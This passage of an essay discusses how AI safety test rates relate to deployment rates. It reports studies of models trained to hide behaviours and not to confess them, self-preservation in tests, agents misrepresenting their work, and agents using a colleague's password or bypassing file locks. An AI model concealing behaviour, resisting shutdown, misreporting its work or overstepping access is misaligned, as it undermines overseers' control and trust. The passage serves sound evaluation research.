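Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, instead trained hidden behaviors into 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents that described it. All then had further training not to confess. An automated pipeline generated 50 scenarios for each model, and every model showed its behavior more often than the original Llama did. Generated scenarios can therefore detect trained behavior as well as prompted behavior, at least when the behavior is known in advance.

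Finding a behavior without that knowledge was much harder. An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations, and in 30.9% when the agent could also read transcripts from Petri's default scenarios. With the transcripts, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but identified an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the default scenarios mostly offer opportunities for serious sabotage and were not meant to cover every kind of behavior.

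The investigator's results also depended on how the models had learned their behavior. Its most effective tool raised its success rate to 87% on one group of models trained on documents. The gain was modest for models trained on sample conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models had also received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. A known-groups test that creates its groups by only one method may therefore make a suite look better than it is.

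Rare behavior is hard to measure even with a well-targeted suite. If a model leaks data in 1% of runs, a suite of 50 independent runs will show no leaks about 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that model from one that leaks in 3% of runs, evaluators would need roughly 770 runs of each. Most of the gaps in the Bloom experiment were far larger than two percentage points.

Separating the two models also does not show that the measured rates are right, because a suite that doubled or halved every rate would still have separated them. The model instructed to defer to users scored about 44%, but its true rate of deferring was unknown. If it deferred at every opportunity, Bloom missed more than half of the cases. If it deferred only under heavy pressure, the 44% may reflect how hard the simulated users pushed more than the model's own tendency to defer.

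### Why a test rate isn't a rate in use

In Bloom's published results, Claude Opus 4.1 showed self-preservation in 85% of runs. Nobody should conclude that it resists its users in 85% of real jobs, since very few real jobs threaten to shut it down. To get from test results to a rate in deployment, a developer has to weight each kind of scenario by how often it occurs:

rate in use = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

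Here p is the unsafe rate in one kind of scenario, and w is that scenario's share of real work. Suppose a company's agent handles only two kinds of job. In one, it sends an account review containing bank details to an outside contractor. In the other, it sends a project update, which occasionally includes private information. The generated test has equal numbers of each, but only one in 200 of the company's real jobs is an account review.

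| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate on account reviews | 40% | 20% |
| Leak rate on project updates | 1% | 2% |
| Leak rate on the test | 20.5% | 11% |
| Leak rate in the office | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The test overstates how often both models leak in the office and ranks them in the wrong order. Model A leaks almost twice as often as Model B on the test, but the reverse is true in the office. The average can be misleading even when every individual result is accurate.

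The mix of scenarios in a generated suite usually reflects the generator's settings more than conditions in real workplaces. When Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to write 100 questions testing for political bias, letting the generator search the web made the questions overwhelmingly neutral and about policy. Adding two example questions made them more politically charged.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and proposes a correction of this kind. It multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 4.9% of hateful ones on a benchmark. Hateful requests are almost three times as common in WildChat, so the weighted rates are about 1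 per 100,000 conversations for self-harm requests and 7 for hateful ones. This assumes that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones in the same category. If they are unusually tricky, the weighted rates will still be too high.

### Forecasts checked against real traffic

Few developers have compared safety test results with what happens after release. Li and colleagues cataloged 40 agent-safety benchmarks and found that none had results validated against real incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how models behave in the real world.

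The most detailed comparison comes from OpenAI, which can replay old conversations with a new model writing the final reply. The conversations are a random sample, so each kind of situation appears about as often as in real traffic, and nobody has to estimate its frequency separately. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tools or producing hateful content, and compared them with the rates in real traffic. They fixed the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the outcomes, and made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

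They compared the forecasts with results from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts aren't machine-generated, but like most generated safety tasks, they overrepresent situations in which models fail. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of the harassment prompts, more than 300 times its rate in real use of about 63 per 100,000 replies. Four successive models gave no unsafe answers to the extremism prompts, but their unsafe rates in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

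Challenging Prompts also predicted changes between models poorly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, about what chance would give. Across all 27 comparable changes, including small ones, replaying conversations got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

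The correlation between predicted and actual rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, makes the forecasts look more impressive than they were. Some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would predict much of the variation. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, replaying conversations was more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, but it was no more accurate on average.

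The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast. To find the cause of such errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's traffic with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, and without those differences no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. Correct weights therefore don't ensure an accurate forecast if the simulated environment differs from the real one.

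### Real conversations and synthetic audits

Researchers outside the AI companies can't usually sample private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five recent OpenAI models. The estimated rates of misbehavior were typically within a factor of about three of the rates in ChatGPT. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, as for the other kinds, and the old chats contain little of the agentic work in which such misbehavior occurs.

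They also made one of the few comparisons between fully synthetic tests and real conversations. They used a judge model to look for any misaligned behavior in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri. The rank correlation was 0.973 for the 11 models in both. This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are invented, long and high-stakes, while most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

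Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two rankings. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misbehavior. Ranking the models again on Petri's scores for deception and sabotage alone would help decide between these explanations. The 11 models also came out while alignment scores were improving, so any two tests that favor newer models would agree fairly well. Neither ranking measures how often any of the models misbehaves in use.

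### Evidence from agents and their users

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent may do something new, and its tools then have to respond. OpenAI tested a simulation on about 120,000 coding jobs from its own employees. A model simulated the tools, with access to the original job, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own jobs, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. This is encouraging evidence for the simulation, but it doesn't test whether replays can predict a new model's misbehaviour.

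In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions from a public collection, cut each one partway through and had a model continue it toward a chosen temptation. In one scenario, the agent's login fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the file it has to edit is locked. In the third, the user only asks questions, and the agent should answer without changing anything.

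Across 900 runs of three models, the rate of overstepping ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's password most often, GPT-5.6 Terra got around a file lock most often, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to treat a question as an order. An overall ranking of the models would therefore depend on how many tasks of each kind the test contained. Basing the scenarios on real sessions makes them more realistic, but it doesn't show how often, in real use, a login fails when a colleague's password is available.

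One result matched evidence from outside the test. Kimi K3 sometimes kept bypassing the lock when the project's instructions explicitly prohibited it, while the other two models stopped. Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3, had already reported that the model could be excessively proactive. This resembles a known-groups test, except that the difference was natural rather than planted. However, the comparison covers only one model, and Moonshot's description is general and gives no rate to compare.

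Simulated users are another source of error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 real people with 31 simulated users on a customer-service benchmark, and finds that the simulated users made the tasks easier and inflated agents' success rates. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that on similar tasks, agents scored lower with simulated users than with real ones when the task was hard, but higher when it was moderately difficult. Changing the model that played the user shifted success rates by up to 9 percentage points. An unrealistically helpful simulated user could likewise make a privacy task too easy.

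### Choosing the denominator

Even a rate measured on real data means little without its denominator. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by a company that employs four of the paper's six authors. On a published test, Ash gave harmful answers to 6.2% of prompts, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. The researchers then screened 20,000 real conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. A model flagged 800, of which Ash's separate safety classifier had already flagged 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations but not in the other three.

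Those three failures amount to 0.015% of all the conversations, 0.38% of the flagged ones, or 3.75% of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. These figures can't confirm or refute the 6.2% from the test, because the test counted harmful answers rather than missing crisis resources. The audit also didn't cover the other six models, so it can't show whether Ash's lead on the test extends to real use.

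Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved a risk, and Ash responded with crisis resources in all six. Zero failures in 600 conversations suggests an overall failure rate below about 0.5%, but that rate is low largely because most conversations carry no risk. Zero failures in the six risky conversations is compatible with a failure rate as high as 46% in such conversations, so the audit provides little evidence about how Ash responds to risk.

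### Combining generated tasks with real data

Random samples are even less informative about rarer dangers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for their true frequency. Generated tasks could similarly be used to estimate how often an agent fails when a hazard is present, and real traffic to estimate how often the hazard occurs.

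Suppose an agent sends 10 million emails a year. One in 10,000 involves private data and a recipient who shouldn't see it, and the agent leaks the data in 30% of those cases, or 300 times a year. A developer who replays 100,000 random emails would expect to see about three leaks. If they saw exactly three, the 95% interval for the yearly total would be about 60 to 880.

Instead, the developer could search a million emails for the dangerous combination, which would turn up about 100 cases, and measure the leak rate on 300 independent generated tasks. The interval would then be about 220 to 380, but it would cover only sampling error. If the private data is twice as easy to notice in the generated tasks as in real emails, the estimate could be far too low. The developer could check for this by replaying the 100 real cases in a sandbox.

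### What scores can show without weights

Developers often have no data on how their agents will be used, especially before a first release. An unweighted test can still show that a behavior occurs, in what circumstances, and whether a fix works in a given scenario. For example, it might show that a confirmation step cuts leaks on account reviews from 40% to 5%, which is useful even if nobody knows how common account reviews are.

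Some comparisons between models don't need weights either. If one model leaks less than another in every kind of scenario, it will leak less overall under any weights, as long as both do the same work and the scenarios cover it. If each model leaks less in some kinds of scenario, the developer can calculate the weights at which their ranking changes. In the earlier example, model B leaks less than model A only if account reviews make up more than about 4.8% of jobs. A buyer who knows that the share is closer to 0.5% can choose model A without measuring it more precisely.
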